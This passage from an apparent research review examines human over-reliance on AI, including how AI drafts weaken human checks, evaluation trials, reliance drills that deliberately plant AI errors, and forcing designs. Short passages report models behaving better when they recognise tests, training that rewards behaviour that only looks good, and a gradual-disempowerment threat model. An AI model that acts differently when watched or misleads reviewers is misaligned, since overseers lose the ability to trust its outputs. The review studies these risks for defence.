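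Developers disagree about where this should lead. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". OpenAI keeps people involved but has AI review all its internal code changes, and Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, named over-reliance by developers as a new risk. StrongDM's rule at least makes it clear that the safety argument has to rest on the AI's performance alone. A company that keeps a human approval step may still be counting on it even though nobody has time to carry it out properly.

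### The "competence shadow" model

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of how an AI's first draft could weaken a human check. The setting is safety engineering, where an AI lists the hazards of a product and an engineer reviews the list. Siddique proposes four mechanisms, each of which leaves the engineer with only part of their ability to find hazards the AI missed:

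- **Framing (80% left).** The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of.
- **Attention (30% left).** The engineer spends most of the time verifying the list.
- **Self-doubt (70% left).** The engineer drops some hazards because the AI didn't mention them.
- **Time (60% left).** Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule.

Multiplying these gives the share of ability that remains, *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. If the AI finds a share *a* of the hazards and the engineer alone would find *h*, the two together find

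*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*.

With *a* = 65% and *h* = 85%, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68%, whereas the engineer would have found 85% without help.

Siddique chose the four percentages as plausible illustrations and did not measure them. Everything depends on them, as other values of *s* show:

| Ability left (*s*) | Where the value comes from | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | An engineer unaffected by the draft | 95% |
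| 67% | Break-even with the engineer alone | 85% |
| 55% | The ten British radiology readers, whose detection of cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39% | 81% |
| 10% | Siddique's illustration | 68% |

Radiology readers aren't safety engineers, but the effect on them was measured, and using it gives a loss of 4 points instead of 17. Siddique's lower figure also relies on doubtful assumptions. The model treats the four mechanisms as separate, but an engineer may search less because of a lack of time, in which case the model counts the same loss twice. It also assumes that 40% less time means 40% fewer findings, but the first hours of an analysis probably reveal more than the last.

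As with the hospital monitor, the pair can do worse than the engineer alone only if the AI is the weaker of the two. With Siddique's percentages, the pair breaks even when the AI finds 84% of hazards, just short of the engineer's 85%. (The paper gives 74%, but its own formula yields 84%.)

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others. If the AI does only paperwork, the expected result is 84%. If three analysts and the AI work separately and then combine their findings, it is 88%. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, it is 90%.

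This ranking is uncertain because the formulas behind it rest on different assumptions. The 88% includes a fixed deduction for blind spots shared by people and AI, which the other formulas lack. With one analyst instead of three, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than the analyst would find alone. That is impossible if the AI's findings are only added to the analyst's. The 90% assumes that the engineer has the full time, while the 68% assumes 40% less. If the engineer who works first also loses 40% of the time, the result drops to about 67%, and the advantage of working first disappears.

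The model is still useful as a list of things to measure. It also makes the testable prediction that the same people, with the same AI and amount of time, will find more if they write their own list first. Tufano and colleagues likewise recommended showing reviewers the AI's findings only after they finish their own review, but their experiment didn't test that order.

### From small losses to a catastrophe

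So far the losses have been local, such as a missed bug or a dangerous command that a tired user approves. Some researchers worry that such losses could add up to a disaster on the scale of a society. The argument has five steps:

1. Many organisations rely on the same few AI assistants, both to do work and to check it.
2. These assistants make the same errors everywhere, so one blind spot affects all their users at once.
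3. People check less and lose practice, so they stop catching the errors and become worse at working alone.
4. Something then requires people to act without the assistants. There may be a long outage, or the assistants themselves may turn out to have a serious flaw.
5. Too few people can still do the work or recognise the flaw, and essential services fail or the flawed system stays in control.

The second step matters because shared errors change the worst case without changing the average. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of overlooking a certain fault. If they use unrelated methods, about ten will overlook it, and the other 990 can warn them. If they all use the same assistant, there is a 99% chance that none will overlook it and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but if every hospital overlooks the fault, there may be nobody to warn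 them. An assessor who studies one hospital at a time will calculate the same 1% risk either way.

A flawed assistant is harder to recover from than an outage, because people may use the assistant, or a closely related model, to look for the flaw. Training could make this worse. Jain and colleagues note that developers use human judgements to train AI systems, and that unreliable judgements can reward behaviour that only looks good. If raters and their AI helper overlook the same kind of error, training may reward it, and the next model may make it more often.

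The evidence gets weaker with each step. Yang and colleagues measured a moderate overlap between what people and AI miss, but the two together still did better than either alone. There is some evidence of relaxed checking and lost skill, but it is mixed and comes from single tasks and short periods. There is no direct evidence for the last step, which assumes that institutions wouldn't notice the decline or respond in time. They often would, since hospitals, for example, can postpone work, call in retired staff or switch suppliers. People who learned from the same textbooks also share blind spots, so the problem predates AI. An assistant whose errors differ from those of its users could make shared failures less likely.

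Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only a rough guide. If each of the last four steps had a 20% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. With a 50% chance for each, the result would be about 6%, roughly 40 times as high, and no existing data could settle which estimate is right.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence even without an outage, a flawed assistant or an AI system that seeks power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Voting and consumer choice may also lose force, because changes in one area weaken people's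 position in the others. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI gains economic power, which it can use to influence laws that might have restrained it.

AI-assisted oversight is one place this could begin. Jain and colleagues warn that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams of people and AI, organisations will have little reason to keep people in most decisions. Based on the figures from Anthropic's experiment, a company that removed the human approval step would lose almost no protection. Each company that did so could defend its choice, and none would have to consider how many others had done the same.

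However, the argument moves from local incentives to a permanent, worldwide loss of control, and voters, regulators and companies could change course along the way. Bengio and colleagues judge such society-wide harm "highly speculative". That seems fair for the whole argument, but not for its first steps, which people can already measure. An assessor at one hospital can find out whether its backup supplier, and the neighbouring hospital that would take its patients, depend on the same assistant, though this wouldn't test the whole argument.

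## Building evaluations that include the human response

Anthropic showed a dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers and found that few stopped it. A test of the model alone could not have measured this. Developers nevertheless rely heavily on model-only benchmarks, which score a system's answers to a fixed set of tasks with no user present.

### What a model-only benchmark cannot detect

Suppose an organisation is choosing between two models. Model A answers 96% of benchmark questions correctly and Model B answers 95%. Model A's errors are plausible, so users accept 80% of them. Model B's errors are easier to spot, so users accept only 40%. Users therefore end up with a wrong answer in 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2% of cases with Model A and 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% with Model B, even though Model A has the better benchmark score.

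The benchmark score also stays the same however long people have used the system, so it can't show whether they check its output less in the sixth month than on the first day, attempt riskier work, or are out of practice.

Ibrahim and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because the errors of more capable systems will look more convincing. Their prediction fits the annotation experiment in which workers caught most invented numbers but few errors that took specialist knowledge to spot.

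An assessor still needs the benchmark because the harm formula requires the system's own error rate. But that rate has become less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in a test than in real use.

### Five decisions before the trial starts

The assessor has to decide which human response to look for, which outcome to measure, whom to compare, how long to continue, and what result would change the release. The first decision largely settles the next three:

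| Response | Outcome to measure | Comparison | Shortest useful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Share of planted errors that people accept | Same cases without the system | One session |
| Complacency | The same share, measured repeatedly | New users of the system | Several weeks |
| Risk compensation | Speed, size or difficulty of what people attempt | People without the system | Weeks to months |
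| Deskilling | Unassisted performance | People who never had the system | Several months |
| Emotional dependence | Time spent with other people; distress when the system is unavailable | People with less access or none | Several weeks |

Outcomes are hardest to define where no answer is clearly right, as when someone asks a chatbot for career advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at what happens to the user afterwards, if necessary days or weeks later. They would call it over-reliance if the user relied on the model and did not reach their goal. This makes over-reliance measurable in open-ended use, but it also counts some bad luck as over-reliance, since someone can follow excellent advice and still not get the job. Randomly assigning some users to a comparison group solves much of this problem, because bad luck should be about equally common in both groups.

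The right comparison group depends on who is deciding what. A developer about to replace an old version, for example, needs a group that uses the old version. If the comparison group uses a rival product, the trial measures only the difference between the two products and can miss a harm that both cause.

The last decision, setting a threshold for action, is the easiest to put off. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Writing down the threshold in advance makes this harder. A useful threshold includes a number, an action and a person, such as "If reviewers miss more than 40% of planted faults, the head of engineering stops the rollout."

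Langer and colleagues contrast such tests with checklists, which cover items such as whether the overseer has had training or whether there is a stop button. Checklists take little effort, but a hospital could tick every item even if its readers miss most of the cancers that the AI misses. Tests with people measure the overseer's performance directly, but they need staff who can run experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues mention the option of starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear. That is reasonable when little is at stake, but when a safety case counts a person as a safeguard, the assessor should test from the start, because the checklist does not measure whether that person catches errors.

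### Interactive trials

In an interactive trial, people do a realistic task with the system for about an hour while researchers record what they do. The researchers usually assign people at random to different versions and plant errors in known places. Anthropic's command experiment was one such trial. These trials can reveal automation bias, misunderstood warnings and confusing controls before release, when developers can still fix them easily.

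For conversations with a language model, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's output a user adopts from turn to turn, and scoring each component of an answer separately. They also propose calibration curves, which compare how often people rely on the model with how often it is correct. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on common tax questions and 60% of the time on unusual ones. If users follow it 90% of the time on both, they aren't adjusting for its lower accuracy on the unusual questions, and a warning on those might help.

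The method is too short for participants who are new to the system to grow complacent or lose a skill. People who know that researchers are watching may also check more carefully than they would at work, or less carefully because nothing of their own is at risk. An assessor can reduce the first problem by recruiting people who have already used the system for months, although those who disliked it will have stopped using it by then.

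### Controllability trials

Carmakers use a stricter form of interactive trial to test whether ordinary drivers can cope when an assistance system reaches its limits. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European carmakers' association ACEA, lists a test with "naive subjects" as one way to give final proof that a system is controllable. The others include an expert panel and the development team's own recommendation.

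By the code's rule, if 20 out of 20 drivers control the situation, the carmaker may conclude that at least 85% of all drivers could. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 86%, 20 in a row would happen just under 5% of the time, so a perfect result supports a rate of at least about 86% with 95% confidence. One driver in seven could still fail. Stronger claims take many more drivers, and a good system becomes less likely to pass:

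| Success rate supported | Successes needed, with no failure | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 82% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich applied the rule to a Tesla Model 3 for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. On a test track, 20 people drove with Autopilot and 19 drove the same model by hand. None had used such systems before. They followed another car for about 30 minutes, and then it swerved to reveal a stationary dummy target. Autopilot could not avoid the target without the driver's help. Three of the Autopilot drivers hit it, and none of the manual drivers did.

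A difference of three collisions between such small groups could be due to chance, but under the rule a single collision is enough to fail. About half the Autopilot drivers also came within one second of a collision at their current speed, while no manual driver did. A criterion based on an average can miss these near-crashes. Autopilot passed one of Wiggerich's three criteria because its average gap was 1.26 seconds, and the criterion required an average of more than one second.

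Different following distances may also have skewed the comparison. Wiggerich preset Autopilot to its shortest following distance, and no participant changed it, while manual drivers chose their own. Some of the lost time may therefore come from following more closely rather than from paying less attention. An assessor could separate these effects by giving both groups the same following distance.

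Even with that change, the result would apply only to drivers using the system for the first time. After a year, some owners will trust the system more, and others will have learnt where it fails. ACEA's code covers development only up to the start of production, so a carmaker can follow it fully without testing anyone who is used to the system. Repeating the trial with 20 owners who have driven the car for a year would fill this gap at modest cost.

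Wiggerich designed the procedure partly because Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, had experts grade driver engagement from features such as icons and displays. Nobody had measured how those features affected drivers' behaviour. Makers of AI assistants could use the procedure with little change by letting people work with an agent for an hour, having it propose one clearly harmful action, and counting how many people stop it.

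### Trials that last for months

In a longitudinal randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some people to use the system and others to go without it, then measure both groups repeatedly. This is the best way to detect complacency, deskilling and emotional dependence. A withdrawal test at the end, in which users work without the system, shows whether they have lost skill.

These trials often fail because the comparison group starts using a similar tool or because users who are doing badly drop out. Suppose 100 people start using a companion chatbot, 30 become lonelier, and 20 of those 30 quit the study. Only 10 of the remaining 80 are lonelier, so the harm appears to affect 12.5% of users when it affected 30%. Researchers should therefore keep contacting people who stop using the product.

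Testing for dependence by taking a chatbot away needs care when the chatbot gives emotional support, because the test may reveal dependence by causing distress. A less harmful design would reduce access gradually, with consent and help available, or study what users do during an unplanned outage.

### Field tests and NIST's ARIA programme

Field tests let people use a system roughly as they would in ordinary life. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes them in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines field testing with two other levels of testing. Model testing uses preset prompts to confirm what an application can do, and red teaming has people try to make it fail.

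*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning a meal and planning a journey. Field testers chatted until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Professional assessors separately annotated 508 dialogues from the three levels.

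Example scores published by NIST (2025) show why testing with preset prompts can't replace testing with users. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk. On whether the application broke its rules, a meal planner scored 5.33 with preset prompts and 2.50 with field testers. A travel planner scored slightly higher with field testers, at 3.42 compared with 3.00.

Field testers of one television application gave it the lowest possible risk score when asked whether it had revealed spoilers, but assessors gave the testers' dialogues 3.26 for broken rules. The questions differed, because withholding harmless information also counted as breaking the rules. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely on users to report a system's errors.

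The pilot came close to measuring over-reliance. Testers rated statements such as "I can rely on the application" and said how likely they were to cook the suggested meal, but these answers measure attitudes and intentions rather than behaviour. NIST could come closer to measuring behaviour by linking each tester's answer to the assessors' verdict, which would show how many people planned to cook a meal that conflicted with their own dietary restrictions.

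One conversation per task can't show how habits change either. NIST had planned field tests with thousands of people, several sessions and control conditions, which would be much better suited to this hazard. ARIA also doesn't certify systems, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so taking part does not amount to passing. In August 2026 NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. A planning manual for ARIA-style tests followed in September.

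### Usage data after release

Once a product is on sale, its developer can watch millions of users for years at little extra cost. After every update, the developer can check the logs for early signs of complacency or risk compensation, such as users approving actions faster than they used to, opening fewer sources or handing over larger tasks.

Developers can rarely tell from logs whether a user was right. To find out, they have to plant errors or inspect the work later. Users who leave also disappear from the data. Developers can solve this by following everyone who joined in the same month, including those who leave, or by withholding a feature from a small random group for a year.

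Incident reports are a weaker source. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for over-reliance, and counted an entry only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. But the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so the count can't show how often people rely on a system too much.

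### What OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI now includes one human response, emotional reliance, in the standard safety tests it runs on every major ChatGPT model before release. It announced the change in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that language models grade whether a reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The test conversations represent difficult examples from real use, according to OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5.1.

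OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health experts on the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. It reports that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards on mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that by May 2026 the company had added mental-health benchmarks in which simulated users put pressure on the model.

These tests are worth running because they are quick enough to repeat for every model and can stop the release of one that tells lonely users it is the only friend they need. But they score only the model's replies. Someone could receive nothing but acceptable replies and still talk to the chatbot for four hours a day and stop seeing friends. Testing with simulated users would not detect this harm, even in long conversations, because a simulated user has no social life to measure.

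Tests with real users are feasible. In a 2025 trial, Fang and colleagues, including researchers from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Even so, a developer could run a similar trial on a few models each year, add a group with restricted access, and check whether automated scores predict what happens to people.

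### Reliance drills

A reliance drill tests people at their own work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define it as an exercise that deliberately makes an AI system worse, to see whether users follow advice on a problem they would solve better alone. They set out five steps:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake must matter without being too obvious. If any error is unacceptable, a small one will do. Where speed also matters, managers have to decide how large an error would outweigh the time saved, or plant errors of several sizes.
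2. **Assess the risk.** A surprise drill during normal work is the most realistic. A separate training environment is safer.
3. **Run the drill.** Users pass if they recognise and reject the mistake.
4. **Check for collateral harm.** Investigators correct anything that a user did on the false advice. They also watch for anxiety, low morale and excessive distrust of the AI.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** The organisation begins with a warning and moves on to training if needed. If many people fail, it changes the way it makes decisions, or removes the AI.

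An investigator can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. When asked which heart condition causes wide splitting of the second heart sound, the model answered aortic stenosis. Without the instruction, it usually gave the correct answer, atrial septal defect.

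The main example is a hospital where AI drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error, and the software stops the doctor from sending that draft. At that rate, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day would need about 1,500 working days, or more than six years, to see 60 planted errors. A hospital with 100 such doctors would reach 60 in three weeks. The test can therefore measure the hospital's performance quickly, but it provides very little information about any one doctor, and a manager shouldn't judge a doctor by a single miss.

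Even if staff catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could be about 5%, because people who miss 5% of errors would catch 60 in a row 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The result also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. As with any test that uses planted errors, the organisation needs unaided results for comparison.

Hunter and colleagues draw on the precedent of phishing tests, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Large firms often run these tests themselves, while smaller ones hire specialists, and reliance drills could become a similar service. But a drill can measure a weakness well without fixing it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months, and found that the training shown to people who clicked did not make them more resistant.

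**Fake threats in airport X-ray images** are a closer match, because screeners, like users of an AI system, are looking for something rare. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns straight away whether they caught it. A miss endangers nobody because the weapon isn't real. The insertions also make threats less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones. But screeners may come to recognise the stock images, and their scores would then be a weaker measure of how well they detect real weapons. Planted AI errors need to be replaced regularly for the same reason.

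Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous. For hospitals, they suggest keeping drills away from emergencies and letting some doctors suspend them. Staff should know that drills take place, though not when, and should get an explanation afterwards. Otherwise they may feel their employer is trying to trick them, or switch to AI tools it doesn't monitor. A developer has even less freedom with the public. It can't plant false medical advice in ordinary conversations, because it might not reach users before they act on it.

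Hunter and colleagues also propose a trial of the drills. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second with AI, and a third with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drills might have made students distrust good advice. The trial would show the effect of feedback within an hour, but an employer would also want to know whether the effect lasts until the following month.

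### A protocol for a coding agent

The plan below is for an invented firm with 200 developers in 40 teams of five. The developers use an assistant that suggests a few lines of code at a time, and the firm is considering an agent that writes whole changes for a developer to review. It wants to know whether developers using the agent will miss more faults, lose their ability to find bugs, or attempt riskier work.

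| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Assignment | A random 20 teams get the agent. The other 20 keep the old assistant and get the agent after the trial. |
| Duration | 26 weeks |
| Planted faults | Six per developer in each group, at random times, among about 260 reviews |
| A catch | The reviewer identifies the planted fault. Rejecting the change for another reason doesn't count. |
| Unassisted sessions | 90 minutes of finding bugs in unfamiliar code without AI, before the trial and in weeks 13 and 26 |
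| Usage data | Number and size of changes, and the share that touch critical code |
| Safeguards | The software blocks any change with a planted fault. Drills stop during outages and urgent repairs. |
| Privacy | Developers know about the drills in advance. Managers see results for the two groups, never for individuals. |

The firm assigns whole teams because developers review each other's code, and a mixed team would expose everyone to the agent. Before the trial, five developers from outside the 40 teams look for each type of planted fault without AI. The firm drops any type that fewer than three of them find, since missing a fault that is hard to find without AI wouldn't be evidence of over-reliance. The three unassisted sessions use different code of similar difficulty, in random order.

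A small pilot suggests that the agent's changes contain a quarter fewer serious faults than changes made with the old assistant. Developers currently miss 30% of serious faults, so if they missed 40% of the agent's, the same number would get through per change (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). The firm therefore adopts a 40% miss rate as its main limit. If the comparison group's miss rate differs from 30%, the firm recalculates the limit by the same rule.

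**Precision.** Each group meets 600 planted faults, but results within a team resemble each other. With 30 faults per team and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the 600 are worth only 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) = 245 independent ones. That gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and the firm agrees on these rules in advance:

| Agent group misses | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
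| 30% | 24% to 36% | Release to all teams, because the whole interval is below 40% |
| 38% | 32% to 44% | Keep the agent to 20 teams and continue the drills |
| 50% | 44% to 56% | Stop and redesign the review, because the whole interval is above 40% |

The firm also checks after about eight weeks, when each developer has met two planted faults. It stops early if the agent group has missed half or more of its first 200 planted faults. At that point the margin of error is about 8 points, so even the lower end of the interval would be above the limit.

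To measure loss of skill, the firm compares how much the two groups' scores changed on the unassisted sessions. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 8 points. If the estimated loss is 10 points or more, the firm keeps the agent but schedules regular work without it. If the whole range within the margin of error is below a loss of 10 points, the firm does nothing. Otherwise it repeats the session three months later, before the comparison teams get the agent.

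**Risk compensation.** The 40% limit keeps the number of missed faults *per change* level. If developers with the agent make twice as many changes, the *total* stays level only if they miss no more than 20% of faults, since 2 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30. The firm has to decide before the trial whether to hold the rate per change or the total level. A firm whose customers suffer from every missed fault should probably choose the total, unless the extra changes help those customers more than the extra faults harm them.

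The sessions take 900 hours, planting the faults takes about 300, and checking the fault types takes about 100, for a total of roughly 0.6% of the developers' working time over the 26 weeks. The pilot's estimate of a quarter fewer faults is the weakest number in the plan. If the agent makes only 10% fewer, the limit falls to 33%, and a miss rate of 30% would no longer justify a full release. The firm should therefore have experts inspect a random sample of changes from both groups during the trial.

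### If the model changes before the study ends

A developer may object that such trials are obsolete before they finish. If a new model appears every three months, four will appear during a one-year study, and nobody will want results about the first.

This objection is strong against studies of one model's errors, since the next version will make different ones, but weaker against studies of people, whose habits carry over between versions. A programmer who has stopped reading changes doesn't start again when the model is updated. The trial can also assign people to the product instead of a particular model, and let both groups receive updates as usual. The result then describes what happens to people who use a regularly updated agent for a year.

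In the meantime, it can help to use short-term proxies, which are quick to measure and predict a slower outcome. One example is whether learners ask an AI for hints or for complete answers. In the coding firm, the time developers spend on each review in week 4 might predict how many faults they miss in week 26. Evaluators need to check this prediction in at least one long trial. Otherwise, the AI's developer may improve the proxy without reducing the harm, for instance by adding a delay that makes every review longer but no more careful.

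Staged release, in which a developer gives the product to a small group first and then to larger ones, limits harm while the developer gathers evidence. It works only if each stage lasts as long as the human response takes to develop. Two weeks at 1% of users would be too short for complacency or deskilling to appear. Most developers won't wait six months between stages, but they could release the product more widely while still following the first group, and commit in writing to change the product if that group's results cross a threshold.

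Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm. For this hazard, organisations can avoid much of the dilemma by measuring unassisted performance before the rollout. This first step requires few resources and commits them to nothing, and they can't collect the baseline later.

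### Splitting the work between developer and deployer

Developers may also object that they can't be responsible for their customers' habits. A company that orders its staff to double their output will get hasty reviews however the agent is designed, and the developer may never find out.

That is a good reason to divide the work, because each side can measure things that the other can't:

| Developer | Deployer |
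|---|---|
| Runs interactive trials before release | Measures staff performance before introduction |
| Publishes how many planted errors typical users miss | Runs drills in its own work, with its own deadlines |
| Builds a drill mode that plants errors and blocks their effects | Holds unassisted sessions |
| Withholds new features from a random group and compares | Sets thresholds and names the person who acts on them |
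| Warns deployers when an update changes the kinds of error | Reports misses to the developer |

In the text that Langer and colleagues reprint, the EU's AI Act similarly divides oversight measures for high-risk systems into those the provider builds into the system and those the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out.

A drill mode built in by the developer would probably help most, because few deployers can insert a realistic error into a commercial product and guarantee that it does no harm. The developer controls both the output and the button that acts on it. Smaller deployers could also hire specialists, as they do for phishing tests. Hunter and colleagues suggest that insurers might charge less to organisations that run drills, which would give deployers a reason to pay for them.

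The objection fails for consumer products. A person who talks to a chatbot at home has no employer to run a drill or test their skills. The developer holds the usage data, decides who gets which version and is the only organisation that can compare the versions. It can find out whether users are lonelier after a few months than similar people who used the product less, even though it doesn't control how lonely they are when they start.

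## Choosing countermeasures and testing their side effects

An organisation that has found a harmful response can change what the system does (its function), how it presents its output (its interface), how people keep up their skills (their practice), or what people are expected to do (their role). People may adapt to any of these changes, just as they adapted to the system. For example, drivers who are reminded to watch the road can learn to respond to the reminders instead of watching the road.

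### Changing what the system does

An assistant that gives hints leaves the user part of the work, so the user keeps practising. The best evidence is the Turkish school trial, in which the tutor version largely avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to later grades. Hints may be less useful to someone who has to catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw all of it. A reviewer can probably check more when the whole solution is visible.

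Users can defeat hints by asking for one after another until the assistant has given away the answer. Ryan Baker and colleagues, who study tutoring software, call this "gaming the system". Users can also switch to another assistant that simply answers, and the first assistant's logs won't show that they did.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose a similar approach, "critical AI feedback", for general-purpose assistants. The assistant asks the user questions, or has them complete or check a step, instead of giving a long answer at once. They tried this by adding a short instruction to DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model. When a user asked for a recipe, the model asked questions that made the user think about the request. They offer only three "toy" examples and say that researchers still need to test the effects.

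Their other proposal is disengagement. In the "soft" version, the assistant suggests a break when it detects over-reliance or after a set time. In the "hard" version, it stops responding. They expect people with an addiction to ignore suggestions, so they think hard limits will probably be necessary. The mechanism already exists, because free plans cut users off for hours once they reach a usage limit. But a user who reaches the limit on one chatbot can open another, and the first developer, seeing only its own logs, could conclude that the measure had worked. A trial should therefore measure total time across all chatbots, as well as time with other people.

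These two proposals could conflict. Questions keep a conversation going, so an assistant that asks more of them might preserve a user's skills while increasing the time a lonely user spends with it.

### Making people answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making users record their own answer before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three such designs with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient:

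| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. However, people using these designs still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so having people answer first was not detectably better than making them wait for the AI's suggestion.

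Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who had already given their own estimate still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure.

Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice can make them less accurate overall. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a GPT-4-based assistant either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who answered first scored about 9 points lower.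 The assistant's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial didn't measure how many AI errors answering first would help doctors catch.

Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the assistant, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but transcripts suggested that it didn't. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, then tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. At least three of a model's recommended next steps matched the clinician's in 20.3% of runs before the model saw the clinician's notes, and in 53.8% afterwards. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor could easily mistake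 agreement influenced by their own notes for independent confirmation.

The simplest remedy is to record the person's answer but not show it to the model. This also gives up some benefit. Notes from an expert raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, though part of that gain came from the model copying them. In three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

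People may also type anything to get past a screen that asks for their own answer before showing the system's. If their first answers become faster and less accurate over several weeks, they may have stopped trying or may be losing the skill. A separate test without the system's help can help show which is happening.

Users of AI agents can question an agent's plan before seeing the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. Also asking them what would happen if a step changed may have made the measure less effective.

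Designers also have to decide which action should take extra effort. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for psychologists, the user can confirm the AI's recommendation with one click but has to complete an extra step to override it. The extra step is meant to discourage impulsive changes, but where users rely too much on the AI, it makes a wrong recommendation harder to override.

### Explanations and confidence displays

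An explanation can help a user find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In an experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept right ones and reject wrong ones. Similarly, new raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment did better with quotations than with the AI's verdict and reasoning.

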